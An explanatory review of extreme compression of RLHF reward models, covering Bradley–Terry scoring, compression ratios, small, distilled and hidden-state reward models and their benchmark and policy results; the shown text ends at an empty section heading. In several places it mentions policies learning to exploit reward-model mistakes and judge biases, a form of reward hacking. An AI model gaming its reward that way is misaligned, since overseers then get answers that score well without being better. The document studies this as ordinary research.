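# Extreme Compression of Reward Models and Its Effect on Alignment

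## What a reward model does and how its compression is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the answer. Developers build one because they can't pay people to judge every answer a language model produces during training. Instead, they collect a limited number of human judgements, train the reward model on them, and then train a second model, the policy, to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

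Most reward models are built from large language models and take about as much compute to run. Pan (2025) points out in *Tiny Reward Models* that RLHF needs this compute only during training, whereas systems that use a reward model to filter data or rank answers need it for every answer. Compression aims to reduce this compute by replacing the reward model with a smaller one that should return the same judgements. "Extreme" compression here means making the model tens or hundreds of times smaller.

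The question is how far one can compress a reward model before the policy trained with it gets worse. Answering it cleanly would require compressing one reward model by many different amounts, training a policy with each version, and comparing the policies on a common test. No published study appears to do all of that. Some studies compress reward models but measure only their accuracy, while others train policies on reward models of different sizes without compressing any. Combining these results requires a few definitions that apply to all of them.

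### From preference pairs to a score

Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one of which a person has marked as better. The prompt is usually written $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues collected pairs in bulk for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models. They asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

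The reward model itself is a language model with a different last layer. A language model ends in a layer that rates every possible next token (a word or piece of a word); the developers put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, the scalar reward $r(x,y)$. To connect these numbers with human choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

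The left side is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. On the right only the difference between the two scores remains, and this difference is the margin. A margin of 0 corresponds to an even chance, a margin of 1 to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a margin of 2 to 88%. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

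averaged over all pairs. With a margin of 2 in the right direction the loss is about 0.13. With the same margin in the wrong direction it is about 2.13, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one.

Since only margins enter the formula, the absolute level of the scores has no meaning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. A small model whose scores are all three points below the original's may therefore be a perfect copy, so anyone comparing the two has to compare margins.

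Human preferences are also noisy, which limits how much accuracy compression can remove. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training group with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers outside it with 69.6%. So a fair number of the original model's decisions concern pairs on which people disagree, and a compressed model that reverses some of those decisions is not obviously worse.

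### Three uses of the score

In reinforcement learning the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small, bounded steps. The objective, as Rafailov and colleagues write it, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

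Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy would move into kinds of text that the reward model was not trained on, where its scores are unreliable.

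The penalty makes the scale of the scores matter, although adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. If compression halves every score, the order of each pair stays the same, but the policy is trained as if $\beta$ had doubled. It then stays closer to its starting point and improves less. A developer might conclude that the compressed model ranks responses poorly, when a smaller $\beta$ would have fixed the problem.

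Best-of-N selection samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It involves no training. The scale of the scores doesn't matter, and neither does most of the ranking, because only the top answer is used. The system has to compute N scores for every prompt for as long as it runs, so a reward model that needs little compute saves the most in this setting.

A reward model can also label data. It scores several answers to each prompt, the developer stores a high-scoring one as "chosen" and a low-scoring one as "rejected", and the policy trains on the stored pairs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) lists this use as data selection, alongside policy training and inference. If the developer keeps every pair, training depends on which of the two answers scored higher but not on the size of the margin between them.

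The usual method for training on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model during the training itself. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the objective above. The policy that maximises the objective has a known form, $\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

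The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, which is impractical to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the margin between two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry loss can then train the policy directly. The first term on the right is DPO's implicit reward, so any policy trained this way is also a reward model. This reward model is awkward to shrink because it is as large as the policy, and scoring an answer also requires the reference model. Implicit rewards are generally worse at judging answers than explicit reward models, according to Zhong and colleagues.

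### The compression ratio and its units

The compression ratio is the size of the original model divided by the size of the compressed one. *A Survey on Model Compression for Large Language Models* (2023) defines it this way and distinguishes it from the speedup ratio, which compares running times. *Evaluation Metrics for DNNs Compression* (2023) warns that researchers may compute the compression ratio from different quantities, such as disk space, the number of parameters, or processor usage.

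A worked example shows how far these can diverge. Take a reward model with 70 billion parameters and a replacement with 400 million, the sizes of two models that Pan compares (Pan trained the small one separately, so the 70-billion model was never its source). At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter:

| Model | Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Ratio in parameters | Ratio in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
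| 70 billion parameters | 16 | 140 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion parameters | 4 | 35 GB | 1 | 4 |
| 70 billion parameters | 1 | 8.75 GB | 1 | 16 |
| 400 million parameters | 16 | 0.8 GB | 175 | 175 |
| 400 million parameters | 4 | 0.2 GB | 175 | 700 |

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, and the third row shows the most it can compress a model. Going from 16 bits to 1 bit shrinks the weights by a factor of 16, or slightly less in practice because quantized formats also store scaling factors. A compression ratio in the hundreds therefore requires removing parameters.

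A paper could correctly report the compression in the last row as 175-fold or 700-fold. Compression can also be measured by computation. A standard transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so both versions of the small model need about 175 times fewer operations per score than the original. The 4-bit version may well run faster because it moves less data through memory, but it does the same amount of arithmetic.

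Some papers define the compression ratio differently. *TensorSLM* (2025), on compressing small language models for low-end devices, divides the number of parameters removed by the number that remain, so a model cut to half its size has a ratio of 1 instead of the usual 2. The difference is large for mild compression but trivial at 175 times, where this definition gives 174.

*EfficientLLM* (2025) measures compression by dividing the original model's size in bytes by the compressed model's, then multiplying by the share of performance that the compressed model keeps. This is meant to penalise compression that ruins the model, but the penalty is too weak for reward models. If the original picks the better answer in 90% of pairs and a replacement 175 times smaller guesses at random, the replacement is still right half the time. The formula then gives 175 × 50/90, or about 97, for a model that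 cannot tell better answers from worse ones. It is safer to report size and quality separately.

### Small reward models and small policies

Compressing a policy, the model that users talk to, reduces the compute needed for every reply. Compressing a reward model instead reduces the compute needed for training, or for selecting answers in best-of-N. It does not change the size or speed of the policy that reinforcement learning produces.

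Developers also commonly train a policy with a reward model that was smaller than the policy from the start, as in the well-known historical case of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters for all of them. The largest policy was thus about 29 times the size of the reward model, while the smallest was less than a quarter of its size.

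Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model partly for practical reasons. A 175-billion-parameter model could potentially fit held-out preferences better, but its training was less stable. The instability mattered because they also used the reward model to initialise PPO's value function, a network that predicts future reward. Running both networks at 175 billion parameters would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. They write that in preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models "led to equally strong PPO models". This claim appears in an appendix without supporting numbers, so it is closer to testimony from people who tried both sizes than to a measurement.

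The 6-billion-parameter reward model began as a version of GPT-3 of that size and was not derived from a larger reward model, so the factor of 29 is not a compression ratio. In the paper's most famous comparison, labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT policy to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This result does not bear on reward models, because the small model was the policy, and its reward model was more than four times as large. The InstructGPT case does support the claim that a large policy can learn from a much smaller reward model, but it does not show how much a reward model loses when someone shrinks it.

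### Retained gain

To judge compression by its effect on the policy one needs three measurements on the same test: the policy before any training with a reward model, the policy trained with the original reward model, and the policy trained with the compressed one. Retained gain is the fraction of the improvement that survives:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{\text{compressed} - \text{start}}{\text{original} - \text{start}}$$

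Suppose the test reports a win rate, the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's answer to that of a fixed reference model. AlpacaEval does this with a language model as the judge. The starting policy wins 24% of comparisons, the policy trained with the original reward model 40%, and the policy trained with the compressed one 38%. The retained gain is (38 − 24)/(40 − 24) = 14/16, or 87.5%. Dividing 38 by 40 would give 95%, which overstates the compressed model's performance because it counts the 24 points that the starting policy already had.

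The measure is unreliable when training with the original reward model barely raised the win rate. If the win rate rose only from 24% to 26%, a one-point error in the compressed model's result would shift the retained gain by 50 percentage points. Values above 100% are possible and need not be errors, because the original reward model predicts human preference imperfectly, and a compressed version might by luck have fewer of the flaws that a policy learns to exploit. A negative value means that training with the compressed model left the policy worse than it started. The fraction isolates the effect of compression only if both training runs use the same starting policy and the same prompts, and each uses a value of $\beta$ suited to the scale of its reward model's scores.

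### Why pairwise accuracy is not enough

Training a policy takes a lot of compute, so most work on small reward models reports the reward model's accuracy instead. The standard test has been *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a set of prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately and wins if the chosen one scores higher. Guessing yields 50%. The four core sections hold 2,985 prompts: 358 of ordinary chat, 456 of harder chat with trick questions, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning, where, for example, one program is correct and the other has a bug. For policies trained with DPO, the benchmark compares the implicit rewards of the two answers.

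This kind of test checks only whether each margin is positive or negative, not how large it is. If compression shrank every margin from 3 to 0.1, accuracy would not change, but the model would behave very differently in reinforcement learning. The test also uses a fixed set of answers, mostly written by other models. A policy in training keeps producing new answers and moves towards those the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

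*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results. The benchmark mostly sets one correct answer against three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first version. The study had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on seven tests that included mathematics, coding and chat. Benchmark accuracy and the quality of the picked answers had a correlation of 0.87. This strongly supports using accuracy to predict best-of-N results, but the 113 models differed widely in quality. The correlation could be much weaker among models only a few points apart, as is usual after mild compression.

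The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy, which averaged 54.1 over nine tasks before training. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies that were about equally good, averaging near the 60.3 that the same starting model reached with DPO. This suggests that compression could lower a reward model's accuracy by many points before the policy suffered. However, the comparison used the best intermediate checkpoint from each set of runs, so it doesn't show whether any policy improved at first and deteriorated later.

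Some reward models with top benchmark scores produced clearly worse policies. The largest drops came when the reward model and the policy had different starting points, such as when a reward model built on Llama Instruct was used to train the Tulu policy. This makes experiments on extreme compression harder to interpret, because a developer who wants a model hundreds of times smaller will often have to take it from another model family. If the policy then gets worse, the cause could be the smaller size or the different family, and only a test with a small reward model from the policy's own family could separate the two.

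## Ways to make a reward model much smaller

A developer who wants a compression ratio in the hundreds needs a model with fewer parameters. The developer can train a small language model as the reward model, train a small model to copy a large one's judgements, or attach a tiny scoring layer to a language model that is already running. Some researchers also use "compression" for a technique that narrows the information inside a reward model without changing its size.

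### Training a small model directly

Pan built the TinyRM models from ModernBERT, a language model with versions of 150 and 400 million parameters. ModernBERT is a masked language model, trained to fill in blanked-out words using the text on both sides of the gap, whereas most language models predict each token only from the text before it. Masked language models classify and retrieve text well for their size.

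Pan first tried the usual design, with a scoring layer on top of the model, and then a version that classified each token as part of a good or a bad answer. Neither worked well. Results improved when Pan turned the task into a fill-in-the-blank question. The prompt gives an instruction, two answers numbered 0 and 1, and a sentence that ends with a blank for the number of the better answer. Training raises the probability that the model fills the blank with the right number.

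Pan combined this prompt with two techniques that limit how far training can change the model. DoRA, a kind of low-rank tuning, separates each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction, and updates the direction using a correction with few parameters. Layer freezing leaves the lower layers unchanged to preserve their general knowledge of language. DoRA clearly beat full tuning on reasoning, but Pan did not systematically test the components one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown.

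Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety, and also one generalist on all the data. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent:

| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Three specialists | 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| One generalist | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
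| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The 70-billion-parameter model is 41 points better than guessing. The large specialists keep 89% of that advantage and the generalist only 62%.

The specialists' result depends on knowing each prompt's domain. RewardBench sorts its prompts by domain, so Pan could send each one to the right specialist. A deployed system would have to identify the domain itself and store all three models. Together they have 1.2 billion parameters, which lowers the compression ratio, measured in stored parameters, from 175 to 58. Pan tried to merge the specialists by averaging their weights, but the merged model did not perform well in every domain.

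TinyRM also reads both answers in one prompt, which is probably easier than scoring them separately, as RewardBench officially does, and Pan acknowledges that the comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model is not like for like. TinyRM chooses between two answers without scoring either, which limits its uses. It can label pairs for DPO. For best-of-16 selection, a knockout tournament would take 15 comparisons with two answers to read in each, or about twice the computation of 16 separate scores. PPO needs a score for a single answer, which a developer would have to derive, for instance by comparing every answer with a fixed reference answer. Pan trained no policy, so this approach is untested.

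The large specialists are weakest at chat, although some extra training on conversations raised their chat accuracy from 78.8% to 83.9%. Pan suspects that larger models benefit from earlier conversational training, and that good public preference data for chat is scarce. This weakness matters for alignment as measured by AlpacaEval, which consists largely of open-ended requests.

### How accuracy falls with size

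Comparing TinyRM with a 70-billion-parameter model mixes the effect of size with those of architecture, training data and scoring format. The Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models separate these better, because their developers used one recipe at several sizes. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, measured their accuracy on RewardBench at 16 bits, as the baseline for a study of quantization:

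| Parameters | Built on | Accuracy (%) | Errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Qwen3 | 95.1 | 4.9 |
| 4 billion | Qwen3 | 94.9 | 5.1 |
| 3 billion | Llama 3.2 | 93.2 | 6.8 |
| 1.7 billion | Qwen3 | 92.1 | 7.9 |
| 1 billion | Llama 3.2 | 88.4 | 11.6 |
| 0.6 billion | Qwen3 | 87.5 | 12.5 |

Halving the model from 8 to 4 billion parameters lowers the benchmark score by only 0.2 points. The drop grows with each further halving, and going from 1.7 to 0.6 billion lowers the score by 4.5 points. Over the whole range, a 13-fold reduction in size multiplies the number of errors by 2.5. The benchmark may explain part of the small difference between the largest models, since a model that is right 95% of the time has little room to improve. The range stops well short of extreme compression. A hundredfold reduction of the largest model would leave 80 million parameters, and extrapolating that far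 would be guesswork.

Shewale and colleagues count every pair equally. If Pan's domain scores are weighted the same way, TinyRM's large specialists reach 87.3%, its generalist 75.8% and the 70-billion-parameter model 90.9%. The smallest Skywork model reaches 87.5% with a single set of weights for all domains, and it scores each answer separately. It is only one and a half times the size of TinyRM's generalist, so the generalist's poor result is probably due more to its training than to its size.

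The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model beats the 70-billion-parameter model in Pan's comparison by four points, so the larger model was far from the best that a reward model can do. The loss from being 175 times smaller would look bigger against a stronger large model.

Even at a fixed size, the choice of starting model has a large effect on a reward model's performance. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 chat models with between 494 million and 10.3 billion parameters. Most developers at the time built on Llama 3. Replacing it with the best model of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%.

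A reward model's score also depends on how its starting model was trained. A reward model built on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9, while one built on an instruction-tuned version scored 84.2. This 11-point gap is larger than the gap between the smallest and largest Skywork models. A developer who compares one small model with one large one could easily attribute a difference to size when it comes from the choice of starting model.

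### Distilling a large judge

The Skywork recipe uses a lot of preference data. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 40 million examples for the 8-billion-parameter version. In distillation, a large model's judgements can replace human labels, and a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the judgements of the large one (the teacher). Usually the teacher only picks the better of two answers, and the student trains on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, as it would on human labels. Each label is one bit, so it doesn't show how much better the answer is or why.

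Zhou and colleagues used the teacher for more than labels. They had it score both answers, and trained the student to match the difference between the scores. If $s(x,y)$ is the teacher's score, the student's loss on a pair is

$$\Big(\big[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big]-\big[s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big]\Big)^2$$

If the teacher gives the two answers 8 and 5 points, the student's margin should be 3, and a margin of 6 is penalized as much as a margin of 0. The Bradley–Terry loss has no such target, because a larger margin in the right direction always lowers the loss on any single pair. The size of the margins affects PPO, so a student that learns sensible ones should be more useful there. However, the teacher's points are not on the Bradley–Terry scale, so a developer may have to adjust the KL coefficient $\beta$.

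Zhou and colleagues also had the teacher explain what was wrong with the rejected answer and then fix it with as few changes as possible. They did this because two answers from different models usually differ in length, format and style as well as quality, and a student can learn to judge by length, format and style. In one example, a rejected answer uses `L[0]` to get the last element of a Python list, and the edited version changes only this to `L[-1]`. The researchers kept an edited pair only if the text had changed enough and the teacher's score had risen enough.

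Finally, the student kept its original output layer for predicting words, which was trained further on the teacher's written answers. This was meant to preserve the student's language ability while it learned to score. The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token if the teacher is an open model with the same vocabulary, but only from the text if the teacher is a closed model such as GPT-4o.

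The student was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters, trained on 10,000 prompts. With GPT-4o as the teacher, a student that learned only from labels scored 70.3 on RewardBench. The score rose to 72.7 with margin matching, to 76.8 with edited pairs added, and to 79.5 with the language training added as well. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the score rose from 71.8 to 80.2. The teachers scored 82.4 and 83.9 when Zhou and colleagues prompted them to act as judges.

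OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, so the compression ratio is known only for the Qwen pair, in which the teacher has about 5 times as many parameters as the student. This student keeps 89% of the teacher's advantage over guessing, compared with 64% for the student that learned only from labels. The extra information from the teacher helps a lot, but the compression is modest, and it is unclear whether the method would work equally well with a student of 300 million parameters.

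Despite its average score, the best student did poorly on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model notices subtle errors regardless of style. The Qwen teacher was right on 52.1% of these pairs, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The student was right on only 34.6%, so it favoured the worse answer in most pairs. The student that learned only from labels scored 19.8%. A policy trained against either student could learn to exploit such systematic mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues instead started from pairs that already had preference labels and kept only those where the teacher agreed with the label, the student reached 40.5% on the hard part. It also scored 84.5 on RewardBench, slightly above its teacher's score there.

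Distillation also works well for specialized reward models. Zhou and colleagues trained a student on 10,000 Arabic prompts, again with Qwen3-14B as the teacher. The student picked the better answer in 85.4% of Arabic test pairs, compared with 83.2% for the best general reward model they tested, which has 8 billion parameters.

Zhou and colleagues, unlike Pan, also trained policies, using students of GPT-4o as reward models. They started from a version of Llama-3-8B with a length-controlled win rate of 8.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and used two sets of prompts and three algorithms: PPO, GRPO (which compares several answers to the same prompt and needs no value function) and DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The six policies trained with the label-only student had win rates between 13.8% and 18.3%. Those trained with the full method's student had win rates between 16.2% and 20.5%, which were 1.9 to 2.7 points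 higher for every combination of prompts and algorithm.

A difference of nine or ten points in the reward model's RewardBench score changed the policy's score by about two points. Switching from PPO to GRPO changed it by 3.2 to 4.1 points. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that policies trained with PPO are fairly insensitive to the reward model's benchmark accuracy within a broad range.

These experiments do not measure retained gain because Zhou and colleagues never trained a policy with the teacher's own scores. Both reward models had 3 billion parameters, so the results compare two ways of training a small reward model but do not show how much a larger one would have added. The AlpacaEval judge was also a version of GPT-4o. A policy trained on GPT-4o's preferences may score higher with a GPT-4o judge than with people, and a reward model that copies GPT-4o more closely would benefit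 more from this bias.

### Scoring from another model's hidden states

While a language model writes an answer, each layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers for every token, called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. If these hidden states already contain information about the quality of the answer, a reward model only has to extract it.

In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B solve mathematics problems. They averaged the model's hidden states over each solution and fitted a linear classifier to predict from that average whether the solution was correct. The classifier was right about 80% of the time, whichever layer the hidden states came from.

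Their reward model, SWIFT, consists of one linear layer. For each token $t$ it joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector and computes two numbers from it, a reward $r_t$ and a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The score of the whole answer is the weighted average

$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

so tokens that matter more for correctness can count for more. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and an embedding layer, with 4,096 numbers each, so the long vector has 135,168 entries. Computing two numbers from it takes about 270,000 parameters. The reward models that Guo and colleagues used for comparison have between 6.7 and 13 billion, which makes SWIFT more than 20,000 times smaller.

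SWIFT was trained on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight solutions to each question, each labeled right or wrong. In best-of-64 selection on the MATH dataset, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 47.2% to 62.6%. The best of the large reward models reached 53.4%.

That comparison favours SWIFT, which had trained on the same dataset and on solutions by the same language model. For a fairer comparison, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the same solutions. Averaged over all their MATH experiments, this model reached 51.1% and SWIFT reached 57.5%. On GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems, they reached 88.4% and 89.0%. SWIFT can be made even smaller. When it used only 4 of the 33 hidden states per token, its average accuracy on three mathematics datasets fell from 74.6% to 74.5%.

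These are impressive results for best-of-N selection on problems with a correct answer. They provide little evidence about human preferences, since SWIFT was trained on correctness labels and the tasks were mathematics, code, common sense and symbolic puzzles. Each SWIFT model also works with only one language model and needs access to its hidden states, or at least its scores for possible next tokens, which many commercial providers withhold.

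*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to safety and truthfulness. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Many of these directions correspond to a recognisable feature of the text. SparseRM counts how often each direction is active in preferred and in rejected answers, then keeps the 128 most strongly associated with preferred answers and the 128 most strongly associated with rejected ones. It then measures how strongly the hidden state of an answer's last token points along each of these 256 directions, and a small network with 512 hidden units turns the measurements into a score.

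SparseRM's small network has 0.13 million trainable parameters, compared with 39 to 108 million for the other reward models in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Their claim that it uses less than 1% of the parameters counts only trainable ones. Every reward model in the comparison runs on Gemma-2-9B, which has about 9 billion parameters, so their total sizes are nearly the same. SparseRM can save some computation because it reads layer 31 of 42, so scoring could stop about three quarters of the way through the model.

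Liu and colleagues then used SparseRM to train policies. In each of five rounds, the policy wrote a pair of answers to every question, one of them intended as the better. If SparseRM gave the intended better answer the lower score, they discarded the pair, and the policy trained on the remaining pairs with DPO. They repeated this with other reward models as the filter, and without any filter. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting policies in per cent, with two safety datasets and the multiple-choice test TruthfulQA:

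| Policy | Filter | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 73.4 | 61.8 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Standard reward model | 77.9 | 65.2 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | GeneralizableRM | 79.4 | 67.8 | 59.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SparseRM | 79.5 | 67.0 | 59.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 78.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Standard reward model | 78.7 | 59.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GeneralizableRM | 78.9 | 61.2 | 64.2 |
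| Gemma-2-9B | SparseRM | 79.9 | 60.4 | 65.2 |

On SafeRLHF, SparseRM improves the smaller policy by 6.1 points and the standard reward model improves it by 4.5, so SparseRM retains 136% of the standard model's gain. For the larger policy the figure is 300%, but only because the standard reward model improved that policy by 0.6 points. Each safety test has 1,000 pairs, so sampling error alone is about 1.3 points on SafeRLHF, and most differences between the reward models are smaller than that. The data support the claim that SparseRM filters about as well as fully tuned reward models, but not that it filters better.

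Liu and colleagues also measured alignment in an unusual way. For safety, they checked whether the policy assigned a higher probability to the preferred of two given answers. TruthfulQA likewise checks which of several given answers the policy assigns the highest probability. Neither test evaluates text that the policy writes, so the results may not carry over to AlpacaEval.

Liu and colleagues also trained a variant called DenseRM, which uses the whole hidden state instead of only the 256 chosen directions. It was slightly more accurate than SparseRM on SafeRLHF (94.7% against 94.4%), but the policy trained with it scored lower (78.7% against 79.9%). They attribute this to the difference between the training data and the policy's own answers, which they found to be larger in the full hidden states than along the chosen directions. The explanation is plausible, but the gap between the policies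 is again no larger than the sampling error.

### When the large model's computation is already paid for

A tiny scoring layer counts as a compressed reward model only if the large model underneath it would be running anyway. This is the case in best-of-N selection, where the language model produces hidden states as it writes the answers. Using those hidden states to score the answers, SWIFT adds about half a million arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model would add about 16 billion.

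*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for reward models of under 0.6 million parameters that take a language model's final hidden state as input. It also notes that generating the answers still takes as much computation as before, so removing a reward model about as large as the language model saves less than half of the total. The memory saving may matter more, since the system no longer has to hold a second large model.

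If the large model did not generate the answers itself, it has to process them before the small layer can score them, and the saving disappears. This happened in part of Sun and colleagues' experiment. They collected answers from three language models, with 2, 7 and 8 billion parameters, but took all the hidden states from the 2-billion-parameter model. Scoring answers from the two larger models therefore required an extra pass through the smallest one.

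Reinforcement learning is a harder case because training changes the policy's weights. A scoring layer trained on the original model's hidden states may score those of the updated model inaccurately. One possible solution is to give the scoring layer the frozen reference model's hidden states instead. This would add almost no computation, because PPO already runs the reference model on every answer to compute the KL penalty. The experiments described here did not test this and used such layers to select answers or to filter pairs for DPO.

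These small layers seem to work better for some kinds of preference than others. Sun and colleagues trained them on Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful datasets, using labels from a larger reward model. Training on 10,000 examples took 28 seconds on a CPU, while a reward model based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma took 79 minutes on a GPU. The small layers matched the Gemma reward model on Harmless but fell behind on Helpful, because the Gemma model gained more from additional and cleaner labels. One possible reason is that hidden states already separate harmful from harmless text, whereas helpfulness has many aspects that a model must learn to weigh.

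A reward model can work with only a small part of a language model's hidden state. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) froze Llama-3.2-1B and trained only a final linear layer of 2,048 weights, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. About 92 weights (4.5%) remained after training on 800 pairs, and about 154 (7.5%) after training on 3,200. The penalty improved accuracy by at least 3%.

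In theory, if only $k$ of $d$ features matter, the best achievable estimation error with $n$ preference pairs is proportional to $k\log(d/k)/n$, compared with $d/n$ if all of them may matter. For $d = 2048$ and $k = 154$, the numerator falls from 2,048 to about 400, so a developer needs about a fifth as many pairs, ignoring constant factors. This reduces the labeling needed but not the compute needed to run the frozen model underneath.

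### Narrowing the internal representation

An information bottleneck is a narrow layer, usually with added noise, between a reward model's hidden state and its score. Training then minimises

$$\text{preference loss} + \lambda\, I(X;Z)$$

where $X$ is the input, $Z$ is the output of the narrow layer, and $I(X;Z)$ is their mutual information, a measure of how much $Z$ reveals about $X$. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more information the layer has to discard. The hope is that it will discard spurious features, which happen to go along with human preferences in the training data but do not cause them. Answer length is a common example.

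Liu and Shukla, in *Compression at a Cost*, tested this on reward models for safety. They trained sparse autoencoders on the representations just before and just after the bottleneck and tracked which features remained as the penalty increased. The spurious features vanished, but the safety-relevant features also weakened. Even at the best penalty, the average RewardBench score was lower than that of standard reward models. Liu and Shukla conclude that the bottleneck makes reward models specialised in judging safety but less capable in general.

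The pattern resembles TinyRM, where the specialists did well but the generalist did not. SparseRM also narrows the representation, to just 256 directions, with no obvious loss. However, Liu and colleagues trained a separate SparseRM for each dataset and tested it in the same domain, so a loss of general ability would not have appeared in their results.

An information bottleneck does not by itself make a reward model smaller or faster. Suppose a developer narrows the last hidden state of an 8-billion-parameter model from 4,096 numbers to 128. The layers that produce the hidden state still have 8 billion parameters and perform the same computation for every score. The compression ratio, in parameters or in bytes, remains about 1.

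### Ratios and costs compared

The ratios below use different units, and only the rows for Skywork-Reward-V2 and RM-Distiller compare total parameters under reasonably controlled conditions.

| Route | Ratio | Unit | Measured cost | Policy trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model: TinyRM specialists | 175 each, 58 for all three | Total parameters, against an unrelated 70-billion-parameter model | RewardBench 86.4 against 91.0 | No |
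| Small model: TinyRM generalist | 175 | Total parameters, against the same model | RewardBench 75.6 against 91.0 | No |
| Small model: Skywork-Reward-V2 | 13 | Total parameters, same recipe | RewardBench 87.5 against 95.1 | No |
| Distillation: RM-Distiller with Qwen3-14B | About 5 | Total parameters, teacher to student | RewardBench 80.2 against 83.9 | Only with students of GPT-4o, and never with the teacher's scores |
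| Hidden states: SWIFT | Over 20,000 | Parameters added to the model that writes the answers | None found: MATH accuracy 57.5% against 51.1% for a fine-tuned reward model | No, best-of-N only |
| Hidden states: SparseRM | 300 to 830 | Trainable parameters (about 1 in total parameters) | Policies about level with those from fully tuned reward models | Yes, with DPO |
| Information bottleneck | About 1 | Total parameters | Lower average on RewardBench, weaker safety features | None reported |

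## Checking which preference decisions compression changes

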